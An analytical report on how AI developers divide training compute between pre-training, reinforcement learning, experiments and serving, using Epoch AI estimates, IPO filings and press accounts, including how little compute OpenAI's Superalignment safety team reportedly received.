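xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made the largest claims about reinforcement learning when it launched Grok 4 in July 2025. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports that xAI said it had used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning as it had for Grok 3. Quantum Zeitgeist's *xAI Launches Grok 4 to Enhance Reasoning and Multimodal Understanding* adds that xAI did this work on its cluster of 200,000 GPUs "at pretraining scale". Taken literally, that phrase would make reinforcement learning about half of the final run.

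This is hard to reconcile with Musk's statement at the launch, reported by R&D World, that total training had also increased by an order of magnitude from Grok 3 to Grok 4. If pre-training stayed the same size and reinforcement learning grew tenfold to match it, total compute would have grown from 1.1 to 2 times the pre-training compute, a factor of only 1.8. For the total to grow tenfold, pre-training would also have had to grow about tenfold, unless nearly all of Grok 3's training had been reinforcement learning.

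The baseline varies too. Jimmy Ba, an xAI co-founder, also gave a factor of ten for Grok 4's reinforcement learning, but relative to that of rival models rather than Grok 3's. Few rivals had published the figures needed for this comparison.

It is also unclear what xAI counted as compute. Quantum Zeitgeist mentions a sixfold improvement in training efficiency. If the tenfold increase already includes this improvement, xAI used only about 1.7 times as many GPU-hours. xAI had published neither a model card nor a description of its training methods when *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* covered the launch, so the statements are best read as evidence of a large increase of unknown size.

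| Model | Pre-training | Post-training | Post-training's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.78 million GPU-hours | 5,000 GPU-hours | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.78 million GPU-hours | 147,000 GPU-hours | 5% |
| MiniMax-M1 | about 1.7 million GPU-hours (estimate, continued pre-training only) | 258,000 GPU-hours (reinforcement learning only) | about 13% |
| Grok 4 | not published | "at pretraining scale" | about 50%, taken literally |
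| DeepSeek-V3.2 | not stated in GPU-hours | over 10% of pre-training cost | over 9% |

The share in the table rises from V3 to R1 and again to V3.2. This is the most reliable comparison because all three models come from the same company. The other two rows are based on an estimate and a slogan.

#### Models that train other models

Newer methods make it harder to decide what belongs to the final run. For V3.2, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in six fields, including mathematics, programming and agentic search, each with large-scale reinforcement learning. It then used them to generate training data for the final model, which went through thousands more steps of reinforcement learning.

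DeepSeek-V4 uses more than ten specialist models as teachers for a single student model. The student writes an answer, the teachers compute their own probabilities for each possible next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards theirs. The compute for this step includes generating the student's answers, running the teachers and updating the student.

Suppose pre-training takes 100 units of compute, each of ten teachers takes 3, and training the student takes 2. Post-training is then 2% of the final run if it includes only the student, and 24% if it also includes the teachers. The released weights are the student's, but the student would not exist without the teachers. A developer that left them out would make post-training look nearly as small as it does for V3.

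### How gains grow with reinforcement learning compute

How much more developers will spend on reinforcement learning depends partly on what they get for it. Khatri and colleagues studied this with more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200, a newer and faster chip than the H800. They mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and measured its success rate on 1,000 problems held back from training. The results followed an S-shaped curve:

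success rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, C is the compute used so far, and A is the success rate that the model approaches but never passes. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises.

If B is 1, for example, a model has made 50% of its possible gain at C_mid, 91% at ten times that compute and 99% at a hundred times. The first tenfold increase beyond C_mid adds 41 percentage points, and the second adds only 8, although it uses ten times as much additional compute.

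The curve lets developers stop unpromising runs early. In the largest test, Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and correctly predicted how the model would perform at 100,000. They ran most initial comparisons for 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours each. They then combined the best choices into one recipe and tested each choice by leaving it out of a 16,000 GPU-hour run. Some methods that looked better in short runs leveled off at lower performance, so a developer choosing only by early results could pick a worse method.

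Many design choices changed only how quickly the model approached its ceiling, but a few changed the ceiling. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling on its success rate from 0.52 to 0.61, and more training alone could not have taken it past 0.52. Experiments that find such a fix can therefore be worth more than a longer final run, which helps explain why developers use so much compute on them.

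The largest run used at most a quarter of the study's GPU-hours. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts individual ablation runs at 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. Two runs of 100,000 GPU-hours would use more than all the post-training listed in DeepSeek's table for R1.

The predictions held for a larger model and for training on mathematics and code together. They are less certain for work that a program cannot easily check, such as writing, and for long tasks that involve many tools. The curve describes one model and one set of training data, so it cannot predict what a better base model would achieve.

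### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

GPT-5 is the clearest case in which post-training may have reduced a model's total training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5, although earlier GPT generations had each used about 100 times as much as the one before. The comparison covers only final training runs. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's total development compute was probably higher, because OpenAI was spending more on research compute.

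Until about September 2024, most language models used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New reasoning methods then made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. If a developer spends $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training, tripling pre-training costs an extra $400 million, while tripling post-training costs only an extra $4 million.

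Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new methods could match a model's earlier performance with a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, the total cost falls from $202 million to $22 million. These dollar amounts are illustrative. In a note to the same article, Epoch AI puts the cost of GPT-4.5 only slightly below that of Grok 4, which was around $500 million. The tenfold estimate is based on limited data, and the saving varies by benchmark.

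This explains why OpenAI could use less compute, but not why it did not apply the new methods to GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI, reinforcement learning on a larger model takes more time and experiments, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors. OpenAI may also have lacked enough suitable training problems. It may also have wanted a smaller model because it is cheaper to serve, although Epoch AI notes that OpenAI could have distilled a large model into a smaller one.

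All of this is inference from outside OpenAI, which published no compute figures that would settle it. Still, the explanation fits what other developers reported. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute from o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, to its successor o3.

#### The forecast for GPT-6

Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. It cites an estimate that post-training compute grows tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pre-training compute, it would reach 10% after four months and 100% after eight. After that, further gains from scaling post-training would require more total training compute.

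OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models, but the forecast, though plausible, remains unconfirmed. If Epoch AI is right about GPT-5, a better model can use less training compute, so benchmark scores cannot test the forecast. Only a figure for GPT-6's training compute, including post-training, would settle the question. Outsiders cannot calculate post-training compute from a model's size and number of training tokens.

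DeepSeek offers some indirect support. Its larger V4 model, V4-Pro, has 49 billion active parameters and trained on 33 trillion tokens, so its pre-training took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times as much as V3's. This means at least one developer increased pre-training again after expanding post-training.

### Whether pre-training matters less

Post-training's rising share does not by itself show that pre-training matters less, since the share can rise whether pre-training shrinks or grows. In Epoch AI's example, post-training rises from 1% to 9% of the total because pre-training shrinks, while spending on post-training does not increase. But if a developer's total compute grows tenfold while post-training rises from 10% to 40% of it, pre-training still grows almost sevenfold.

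A stronger base model also gets more out of reinforcement learning. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) highlights a result from Khatri and colleagues in which a larger model matched and then surpassed an 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Pre-training the larger model presumably took more compute, so the comparison does not show which model used less compute overall. It does suggest that extra pre-training can substitute for some post-training, and GPT-5 suggests that the reverse is also possible.

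*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) looks for the best division of compute between pre-training and post-training. At each total budget, it compares about 400 combinations of model size and pre-training tokens, with the remaining compute going to reinforcement learning. At small budgets, more pre-training was the better use of compute. As the budget grew, the best results came from larger models and a larger share of compute for reinforcement learning.

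The same study found a correlation of 0.73 between the amount of pre-training data and the ceiling for reinforcement learning in a family of 20-million-parameter models. A developer that cut pre-training too far would therefore see the gains from reinforcement learning level off sooner. But these models are thousands of times smaller than DeepSeek's, so the study is better evidence for the direction of the trend than for any particular split.

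The division also depends partly on how developers label the stages. MiniMax counts its 7.5 trillion extra tokens as pre-training, but it chose them to prepare the model for reinforcement learning and raised the proportion of science, code, books and reasoning material to 70%. If MiniMax had classed this work as post-training, that stage would account for almost all of the compute it used to turn MiniMax-Text-01 into M1.

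## Financial filings and outside estimates

Technical reports usually leave out experiments, but a company has to pay for the chips those experiments use. Its *R&D compute spending* is the money it spends in a period on computing for research and model building, as opposed to serving users. If outsiders know this total and can estimate what the company's released models cost to train, they can estimate the share spent on final training runs.

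Denain and Wu made this calculation for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. They compared the results with an earlier estimate for OpenAI by Epoch AI. Epoch AI published both pieces of work.

### How the estimates work

The spending figures for MiniMax and Z.ai come from the documents they published for their initial public offerings (IPOs). OpenAI's come from documents it gave investors in September 2024, which journalists later saw, so the figures include projections for the last quarter of the year. Epoch AI does not consider them fully reliable but finds them plausible, because OpenAI had about $3.7 billion in revenue that year and was widely reported to be losing a lot of money.

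Denain and Wu then listed each company's released models and took the training FLOP of most of them from Epoch AI's database. If a company released both a base model and a fine-tuned version, they counted the base model's training only once. They converted the FLOP to dollars, added up the costs and divided the total by the company's reported spending. They matched each spending period with the models released one quarter later.

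They ran a simulation with 50,000 draws to carry the uncertainty through to the total. For each draw, they picked a utilization, a price, and a FLOP count for any model whose training compute is unclear, then calculated the total. The middle 90% of the results form a 90% interval. Within a draw, they used the same price and utilization for every model because market conditions affect all of a company's runs at once. Drawing these values separately for each model would let high and low guesses cancel out and make the interval too narrow.

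Epoch AI estimated the compute cost of GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model, from the cluster rather than from FLOP because it knew more about the cluster. It multiplied 40,000 to 100,000 H100s by 90 to 165 days and by $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour.

| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending period | 2024 | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
| Releases counted | April 2024 to March 2025 | January to December 2025 | October 2024 to September 2025 |
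| R&D compute spending | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Final runs' share | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Implied cost of final runs | $480 million | $32 million | $27 million |

### How uncertain the shares are

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video generator, Hailuo 02. The company did not publish enough detail to calculate the model's training compute, so Denain and Wu estimated its cost, with a median of $18 million and a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million. They consider this reasonable because Hailuo brought in 32.7% of MiniMax's revenue in 2025, and companies tend to spend more on training their most commercially important models.

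Leaving out the Hailuo family lowers MiniMax's share from 22.6% to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. The remaining models' final runs cost about $17 million. Adding back Hailuo 02 raises the share to 16% at the bottom of its range and 48% at the top.

Denain and Wu point out that 12.2% is too low an estimate for the other models, because they removed Hailuo's final training but left its experiments in the total. If Hailuo's share of R&D compute matched its share of revenue, final runs would make up 18% of the remaining compute.

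The published figures for MiniMax are also not fully consistent. Denain and Wu say Hailuo 02's $18 million is about 40% of the company's training compute for 2025, but it is 56% of the $32 million implied by their headline share. Medians from a simulation need not add up, which may explain part of the gap.

Epoch AI's separate breakdown of company spending lists $142 million of R&D compute for MiniMax in the first nine months of 2025. Denain and Wu give slightly less, $141 million, for those nine months plus the preceding quarter. Unless MiniMax spent almost nothing in late 2024, at least one of the figures must cover a different period or different costs. If the nine-month figure is right and MiniMax spent at the same average rate in the preceding quarter, the twelve-month total would be $189 million and the final runs' share would be 17%.

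Most of the uncertainty for OpenAI comes from GPT-4.5. The midpoints of the input ranges put the cost of its final run at about $390 million, roughly four-fifths of the estimate for all the company's final runs. Epoch AI treats the ends of each range as the 10th and 90th percentiles. If the inputs vary independently, the 90% interval for GPT-4.5's cost alone is about $170 million to $900 million, or 3% to 18% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending.

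The other OpenAI models are even harder to estimate individually. Epoch AI's estimate for the video model Sora Turbo ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP. At 33% utilization and $2 per GPU-hour, the top of that range would cost about $170 million and the bottom less than $2 million.

Z.ai's estimate uses the same price and utilization assumptions as MiniMax's. Uncertainty in those two inputs alone would give its 12.3% figure for pre-training a 90% interval of roughly 6% to 25%.

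The main finding is fairly secure even with intervals this wide. Final runs would reach half of R&D compute spending only if their cost had been underestimated by a factor of five for OpenAI and four for Z.ai. For MiniMax the factor is only 2.2, so its result is the least certain.

### What the rest of the spending includes

The shares measure spending, and experiments usually do less computation per dollar than final runs. If final runs had twice the average utilization of everything else, they would still account for a minority of the FLOP at all three companies, about 18% at OpenAI, 37% at MiniMax and 22% at Z.ai.

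The remaining 90% of OpenAI's spending, outside the final runs, includes basic research, synthetic data and models the company never released, so not all of it went to experiments in the ordinary sense. Some of the synthetic data may have gone straight into a released model, and a developer could reasonably count the cost of generating it as part of producing that model. The estimates can't separate these uses because the remainder is calculated by subtracting the cost of the final runs from total spending.

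Denain and Wu also leave out models that the companies sold to customers but did not release publicly. They expect this to make little difference, since such models were probably small adaptations of released ones.

Timing matters more, especially for a company growing as fast as Z.ai. According to Epoch AI, Z.ai spent $183 million on R&D compute in the first half of 2025. That is 85% of the 12-month total of $216 million that Denain and Wu used, so the company spent only about $33 million in the second half of 2024. Much of the later money may have gone to models that Z.ai released after September 2025, which the estimate does not count. If half of the $183 million went to those models, final runs would make up 21% of the remaining spending instead of 12.3% of the total.

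Z.ai's figure has another gap, which affects the share in the opposite direction. MiniMax rents all its research computing, but Z.ai owns and leases some equipment. The $216 million covers only fees to outside computing providers, because Z.ai does not separately report its research spending on that equipment. Denain and Wu think Z.ai relied mainly on outside providers. If its own equipment added a quarter to the total, the final runs' share would fall to just under 10%.

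### Whether followers need fewer experiments

A developer that trails the leading companies can read their papers, pick up rumours about their methods and train on their models' outputs. Sometimes just knowing that something is possible helps. Denain and Wu reason that such a developer should be able to skip many experiments and put more of its R&D compute into final runs. If so, MiniMax and Z.ai should put a larger share of their R&D compute into final runs than OpenAI does.

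MiniMax fits the prediction. Anthropic has also accused it of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude to use for distillation, which is separate evidence that it learned from a leader. Z.ai does not clearly fit, since its 12.3% is close to OpenAI's 9.6%. The company Andon Labs found that Z.ai's GLM-5 model often identifies itself as Claude, but Denain and Wu give this little weight because the model could have learned to do so from AI-written text on the web.

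The MiniMax evidence for the hypothesis also depends on including its Hailuo video models. Without them, MiniMax's share is almost identical to Z.ai's, and the interval around it includes the estimates for all three companies.

#### Evidence from copying and distillation

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers how much a company with a tenth of the leaders' compute can gain by learning from them. Copying can be quick. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several companies released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and guesses that o1 took ten times as much. But these figures cover only final training, so they don't show how many experiments DeepSeek avoided.

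Distillation may save more. Other developers can use about 4 billion tokens of R1's output to distil its reasoning into a smaller model, and MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion tokens from Claude. Epoch AI roughly estimates that distillation could let a follower get several times as much from its compute, though probably not ten times as much.

Smaller students gain less from distillation. On AIME, a mathematics competition used as a benchmark, R1 scored 79.8%, a student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Distillation also does not replace large-scale reinforcement learning, which a follower probably still needs for reasoning across many kinds of task. The follower would then have many experiments to run, since over 90% of the GPU-hours for reinforcement learning on Olmo 3 went to experiments.

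Epoch AI argues that AI developers still need experiments even when they can learn from leaders, because MiniMax and Z.ai still spend far more on experiments than on final training runs. This is a good argument against the strongest version of the hypothesis, but it does not measure how much the two companies saved by learning from leaders.

The final runs' share of spending is a poor measure of how much a follower saves by copying, because copying can make both the experiments and the final run cheaper. Suppose a leader spends $900 million on experiments and $100 million on the final run, and a follower matches the model by spending $90 million on experiments and $10 million on the final run. The follower has spent 90% less, but the final run is still 10% of its total.

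The dollar amounts give a slightly better comparison. Outside final runs, OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion, or 41 times as much as MiniMax and 24 times as much as Z.ai. On final runs, it spent about 15 times as much as MiniMax and 18 times as much as Z.ai. Both followers were therefore further below OpenAI in other spending than in final training, as the hypothesis predicts. But the difference for Z.ai is well within the margin of error, and the one for MiniMax again depends on Hailuo.

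There are also reasons to expect the opposite pattern. A company with little compute has more to gain from risky new algorithms that might reduce the compute it needs, and it has to run experiments to find out whether they work. A leader may prefer proven methods because it would lose far more from a failed run. Leaders can also copy followers, especially those that publish their weights.

#### Why three companies are not enough

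OpenAI is the only leader in the comparison, so the comparison can't separate the effect of leading from the effects of OpenAI's other traits. OpenAI is much larger than MiniMax and Z.ai, operates in a different country and has a different business. Its figure is also for 2024, while most of the models counted for the other two came out in 2025, after the first reasoning models had changed how developers used compute.

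The openly documented projects do not suggest a simple relationship either. The teams behind SmolLM3, Olmo 3 and Moshi all worked at a far smaller scale than the largest companies, yet their final runs' shares of compute differ widely. A stronger test would compare several leaders and followers in the same year, use the same definition of R&D compute, and treat language and video models separately.

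### What companies disclose about research and serving

Denain and Wu hoped that IPOs by OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic would make it possible to extend their analysis. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, filed its prospectus in May 2026, and Anthropic filed in October. Press and analyst coverage of the two filings gives large compute totals but doesn't split them between research and serving users. Most figures for that split still come from the two Hong Kong prospectuses and press reports.

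| Company and period | R&D compute | Serving users | R&D share | Origin of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% | press reports, partly projected |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about 50% | press reports |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% | press reports, partly derived |
| Anthropic, January to September 2026 | $18.8 billion for both | | not reported | amended prospectus |
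| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% | prospectus |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% | prospectus |
| xAI, 2025 | not reported | not reported | not reported | SpaceX prospectus |

#### MiniMax and Z.ai

These are the only two companies in the table whose filings give both halves of the split. A high R&D share can mean that a company has few customers. Z.ai had $27 million in revenue in the first half of 2025, so it needed little compute to serve users. Its 95% R&D share therefore doesn't show that it does more research than OpenAI, which spent many times as much.

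Neither prospectus includes the cost of final runs, so Denain and Wu estimated it from the models themselves. The spending figures end in mid-2025 for Z.ai and in September 2025 for MiniMax. Hong Kong requires listed companies to publish results at least twice a year, so newer totals should exist, though the companies may not break out compute the same way.

#### OpenAI

Only the reports on OpenAI's 2024 spending give more detail than the two-way split, listing training and research separately. They put training at $3 billion, about six times Epoch AI's estimate for all the final runs. Unless that estimate is far too low, "training" must include many runs that did not produce a released model, so the figure is little help in finding the final runs' share. If the estimate is right, final runs took about 7% of OpenAI's total compute spending that year, which includes the cost of serving users.

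OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) says that reported figures imply a roughly even split of compute between R&D and serving in 2025. R&D's share thus fell from about three-quarters to about half in a year, though spending on it rose.

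These totals leave out the compute that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models in its own products. Epoch AI thinks including it might raise OpenAI's total compute by about 25%. Because all of that compute is used for serving, the R&D share for 2025 would fall from 50% to about 40%.

OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 also leaked. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, attributes the disclosure to the journalist Ed Zitron and says the *Financial Times* verified it. The accounts list $34 billion in costs, with close to half going to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute. Microsoft's share is close to the reported $16 billion for cloud computing, but the two figures may not cover the same things, since OpenAI also rents from other suppliers. A breakdown by supplier can't show what OpenAI used the compute for.

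Even half of OpenAI's compute far exceeds what the projects that have published job logs used. Epoch AI estimates that the company was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. Half of those could provide the 8.3 million GPU-hours that went into the whole Olmo 3 family in less than ten hours.

#### Anthropic

The figures for Anthropic's 2025 split come from reporting by The Information, and Epoch AI calls its estimates based on them "somewhat speculative". Anthropic reportedly spent $4.1 billion on training its models. Epoch AI derived the rest from a projected gross margin of 40%, which on revenue of $4.5 billion leaves $2.7 billion for the cost of providing the service. Epoch AI assumed that all of this cost was compute.

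Anthropic's filings make it possible to check the total of $6.8 billion. The company submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to the US Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26 and amended it a week later. Its compute and infrastructure expense was $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and $4.381 billion in the first nine months, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies.

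Spending was therefore about $2.0 billion in the third quarter of 2025, and the press total is right only if it was $2.4 billion in the fourth. That is plausible, since spending reached about $3.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The filings thus support the total for 2025, but they provide no check on how the press reports divided it.

The same line item was $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, when it was Anthropic's largest operating expense (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). In the third quarter it reached $9.863 billion, more than half of the $17.5 billion in total operating expenses given in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

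Anthropic tracks its revenue per dollar of compute, which fell from $2.08 in the second quarter to $1.72 in the third. Calculating this ratio does not require separating research compute from serving compute. Sacra cautions that the ratio does not give a gross margin because the compute expense covers more than serving customers.

Growth rates are not a reliable guide to how Anthropic splits compute between research and serving, because the company also paid more for its chips. Its compute expense rose by more than 75% between the two quarters, while revenue rose by only 47%. If serving costs kept pace with revenue, research spending must have grown much faster, but some of that growth could reflect higher prices. Anthropic attributes its third-quarter operating loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments and $2.0 billion of charges for a donation programme. The short-term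 compute costs significantly more than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts, according to passages quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

Such price differences would distort even a published split in dollars. Suppose short-term compute cost twice as much per GPU-hour, and Anthropic used all of that compute to serve users. The $5.0 billion would then be 51% of the quarter's compute expense but only about 34% of the GPU-hours. A reader who saw only the dollar figures would underestimate research's share of the computing.

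Anthropic has also disclosed about $895.4 billion in future commitments, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. These commitments show how much capacity it expects to need, but it can decide later whether to use that capacity for research or for customers.

#### SpaceX and xAI

xAI's spending is harder to compare because the company owns data centres instead of renting most of its compute. In Digital Applied's *xAI Burned $6.4B Last Year* (2026), an analysis of the SpaceX prospectus, the AI business has $12.7 billion of capital spending in 2025 and an operating loss of $6.4 billion on $3.2 billion of revenue. Capital spending includes equipment that the company will use for years, so it can't stand in for one year's R&D compute.

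According to the prospectus, xAI's two Colossus data centres together have about 1 gigawatt of computing capacity. xAI uses both to train and serve its Grok models, according to *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026). As The Innovation Attorney points out, SpaceX discloses no utilization rate, so readers cannot tell how much of this capacity was idle.

SpaceX now also rents out computing capacity. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic agreed to rent all of the first Colossus site, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and part of the second. The same chips can therefore be included in both SpaceX's capital spending and Anthropic's compute expense. Adding the two companies' figures to estimate the industry's R&D compute would count those chips twice. Some of the chips may also be serving Claude's users instead of training models.

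#### Google and Meta

Outsiders do not even have a reliable compute total to divide for Google or Meta. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to customers and runs Gemini models for companies. The other half supports Google DeepMind and unrelated systems such as recommendation algorithms. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind used the equivalent of 1.0 to 2.5 million H100s at the end of 2025, counting research, training and serving together. Its range for Meta's AI laboratory, 0.6 to 1.6 million, is proportionally about as wide.

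## Insider accounts of who gets compute, including safety teams

Financial accounts can show how much a company paid for chips, but not which teams got to use them. People who have worked inside the companies can provide some of that information. The most detailed testimony is about OpenAI, where a dispute over compute for safety research led several people to talk to journalists.

### How developers divide their chips

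As of 2024, OpenAI reassessed its teams' compute budgets every quarter, according to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for "flex" compute, meaning extra GPUs for new projects. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, when OpenAI turned down its flex requests. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, and others took part in the decisions. A team's share of compute therefore depended on these requests as well as its budget, so a leaked budget would not have shown how much compute the team used.

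Kahn's sources say that Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI co-founder who led the team with Jan Leike, was the only member with enough influence in the company to argue successfully for its compute. Sutskever voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and did not return to work after Altman was reinstated.

Research also competes with products for compute. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (September 2026), Brockman says a compute shortage is one reason OpenAI has had to cut projects. His example is the video generator Sora, which OpenAI cancelled because it could not give it priority. According to The Verge's *OpenAI's executive exodus has one big winner*, Brockman now runs the consumer and business product teams and OpenAI's infrastructure expansion. Kahn's account of who approves requests is therefore probably out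 of date, even if the quarterly budgets remain.

A large training run leaves fewer chips for everyone else, whose jobs have to wait, move or, as on DeepSeek's cluster, stop and resume later. Brockman says Astra was the first model that OpenAI trained on more than 100,000 GPUs. Epoch AI estimates that the company had the equivalent of about 870,000 H100s for research and development at the end of 2025. 100,000 of Astra's GPUs would be 11% of that if each did the work of one H100, or 23% if each did the work of two. OpenAI has probably added chips since then, which would lower both figures.

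In *Turning compute into intelligence*, from the investor-run Air Street Press, Ted Moskovitz describes leading Anthropic's Science of Scaling team, which studies "how to turn compute into smarter models". The team aims to reduce uncertainty before the company commits compute to a large run, lowering the risk of wasting it.

Teams may also get different kinds of chip, so the same number of chip-hours can provide different amounts of computing. In a video for Anthropic's investors, co-founder Tom Brown describes training and serving Claude on several kinds of chip, including Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPUs (cited in Willison, 2026). Google DeepMind's researchers also have to compete for chips with their parent company's other businesses.

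### What OpenAI pledged in 2023

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023 and, in *Introducing Superalignment*, promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Leike wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", as AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023) reported.

OpenAI's 20% commitment was weaker than it sounds. It covered only compute that the company had secured by July 2023. OpenAI also promised the compute for work on "superintelligence alignment" in general, not for the new team alone. It called that team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute, including by scaling up new methods for deployment. However, OpenAI described the team's work as additional to its existing efforts to make models like ChatGPT safer, so it could not fairly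 count those efforts towards the 20%.

The announcement gave no schedule. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether the promise meant 20% each year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years with most of the compute in the fourth. Suppose OpenAI had secured 50,000 GPUs, an invented number. The three readings would then give these results:

| Reading | GPUs in each of the first three years | GPUs in the fourth year | Total GPU-years |
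|---|---|---|---|
| 20% each year | 10,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| 5% a year | 2,500 | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| 1% a year, then 17% | 500 | 8,500 | 10,000 |

The first reading would give safety researchers four times as much compute as the others. Under the last one, OpenAI could have given them almost nothing for three years without breaking its four-year promise, which runs until July 2027.

### What the team received

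About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and that the company's leaders routinely rejected the team's flex requests. OODA Loop summarises a team member's similar account that OpenAI often denied requests for a fraction of the promised compute. Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". That month, OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 people left.

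Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in *The New Yorker* in April 2026 that the team got 1–2% of the company's compute, according to four people who worked on it or closely with it, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #16*. One researcher said most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. Slower chips would make the team's share of the computation smaller still. If the team had 2% of the GPU-hours, all on A100s, and everyone else used H100s, which are about three times as fast, its share would have been about 0.7%.

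The 1–2% is a share of the company's compute, while the pledge was a share of what it had secured by July 2023, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. Farrow and Marantz value the promised compute at potentially more than $1 billion. Spread evenly over four years, $1 billion is $250 million a year, or about 4% of the $6.8 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on compute in 2024. In that year, 1–2% of spending would have been $68 million to $136 million, roughly a quarter to a half of the $250 million. Brockman expected OpenAI to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, and $250 million would be 0.5% of that. The team could therefore have received much less than even a modest reading of the pledge required, but OpenAI could also have kept the whole pledge without ever giving safety 20% of the compute it had at the time.

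Murati's reported reaction is stronger evidence that OpenAI did not intend to keep its compute commitment. According to Farrow and Marantz, when Leike complained to Murati about the shortage, she told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic.

#### OpenAI's response

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. Altman and Brockman answered Leike's criticism on X, thanking him for his work and saying that OpenAI needed to "keep elevating" its safety work. They emphasised rigorous testing of models under development over theoretical work on future ones. Holmes reported in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that the company said it had moved the team's researchers into its wider research division. OpenAI later disputed the researchers' belief, reported in *The New Yorker*, that it was reserving better hardware for profit-making work.

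None of these replies includes a competing figure for the team's compute. When Farrow and Marantz asked about safety, Altman said OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", according to Tech Brew. Brockman went further in the Stratechery interview and said of Astra that "so much of the compute goes into safety and alignment", but he did not say how much. He gave a percentage only for staff, saying OpenAI had assigned 25% of its production engineers to securing its own systems.

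#### How far to trust the accounts

The reports agree on the main point, although some sources may have spoken to more than one journalist. Most of the sources were close to the team, so they had seen its requests go unmet but also had reason to resent this. Kahn's sources asked for anonymity because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, and OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed it to take back the shares of former employees who criticised it.

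Insiders can describe a budget cycle or name the executive who refused a request, but they agree less about causes. Five of Kahn's sources said the compute shortage got worse after the attempt to remove Altman, while another said it had existed from the start.

The percentage is harder to trust because a team member would need to know both the team's compute and the company's total, measured over the same period and in the same units, to calculate it. The reporting gives no period or unit for the 1–2%, and the sources may have been estimating. But even if the true figure was twice as high, it would be far below 20%.

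### Anthropic's estimate of 6%

Anthropic has since published its own figure for safety's share of compute. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes compute allocation as one of three measures of how fast AI is advancing. According to Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, the company said it chose this measure because the split shows where developers are concentrating their efforts and because compute is easier to verify than most other research inputs.

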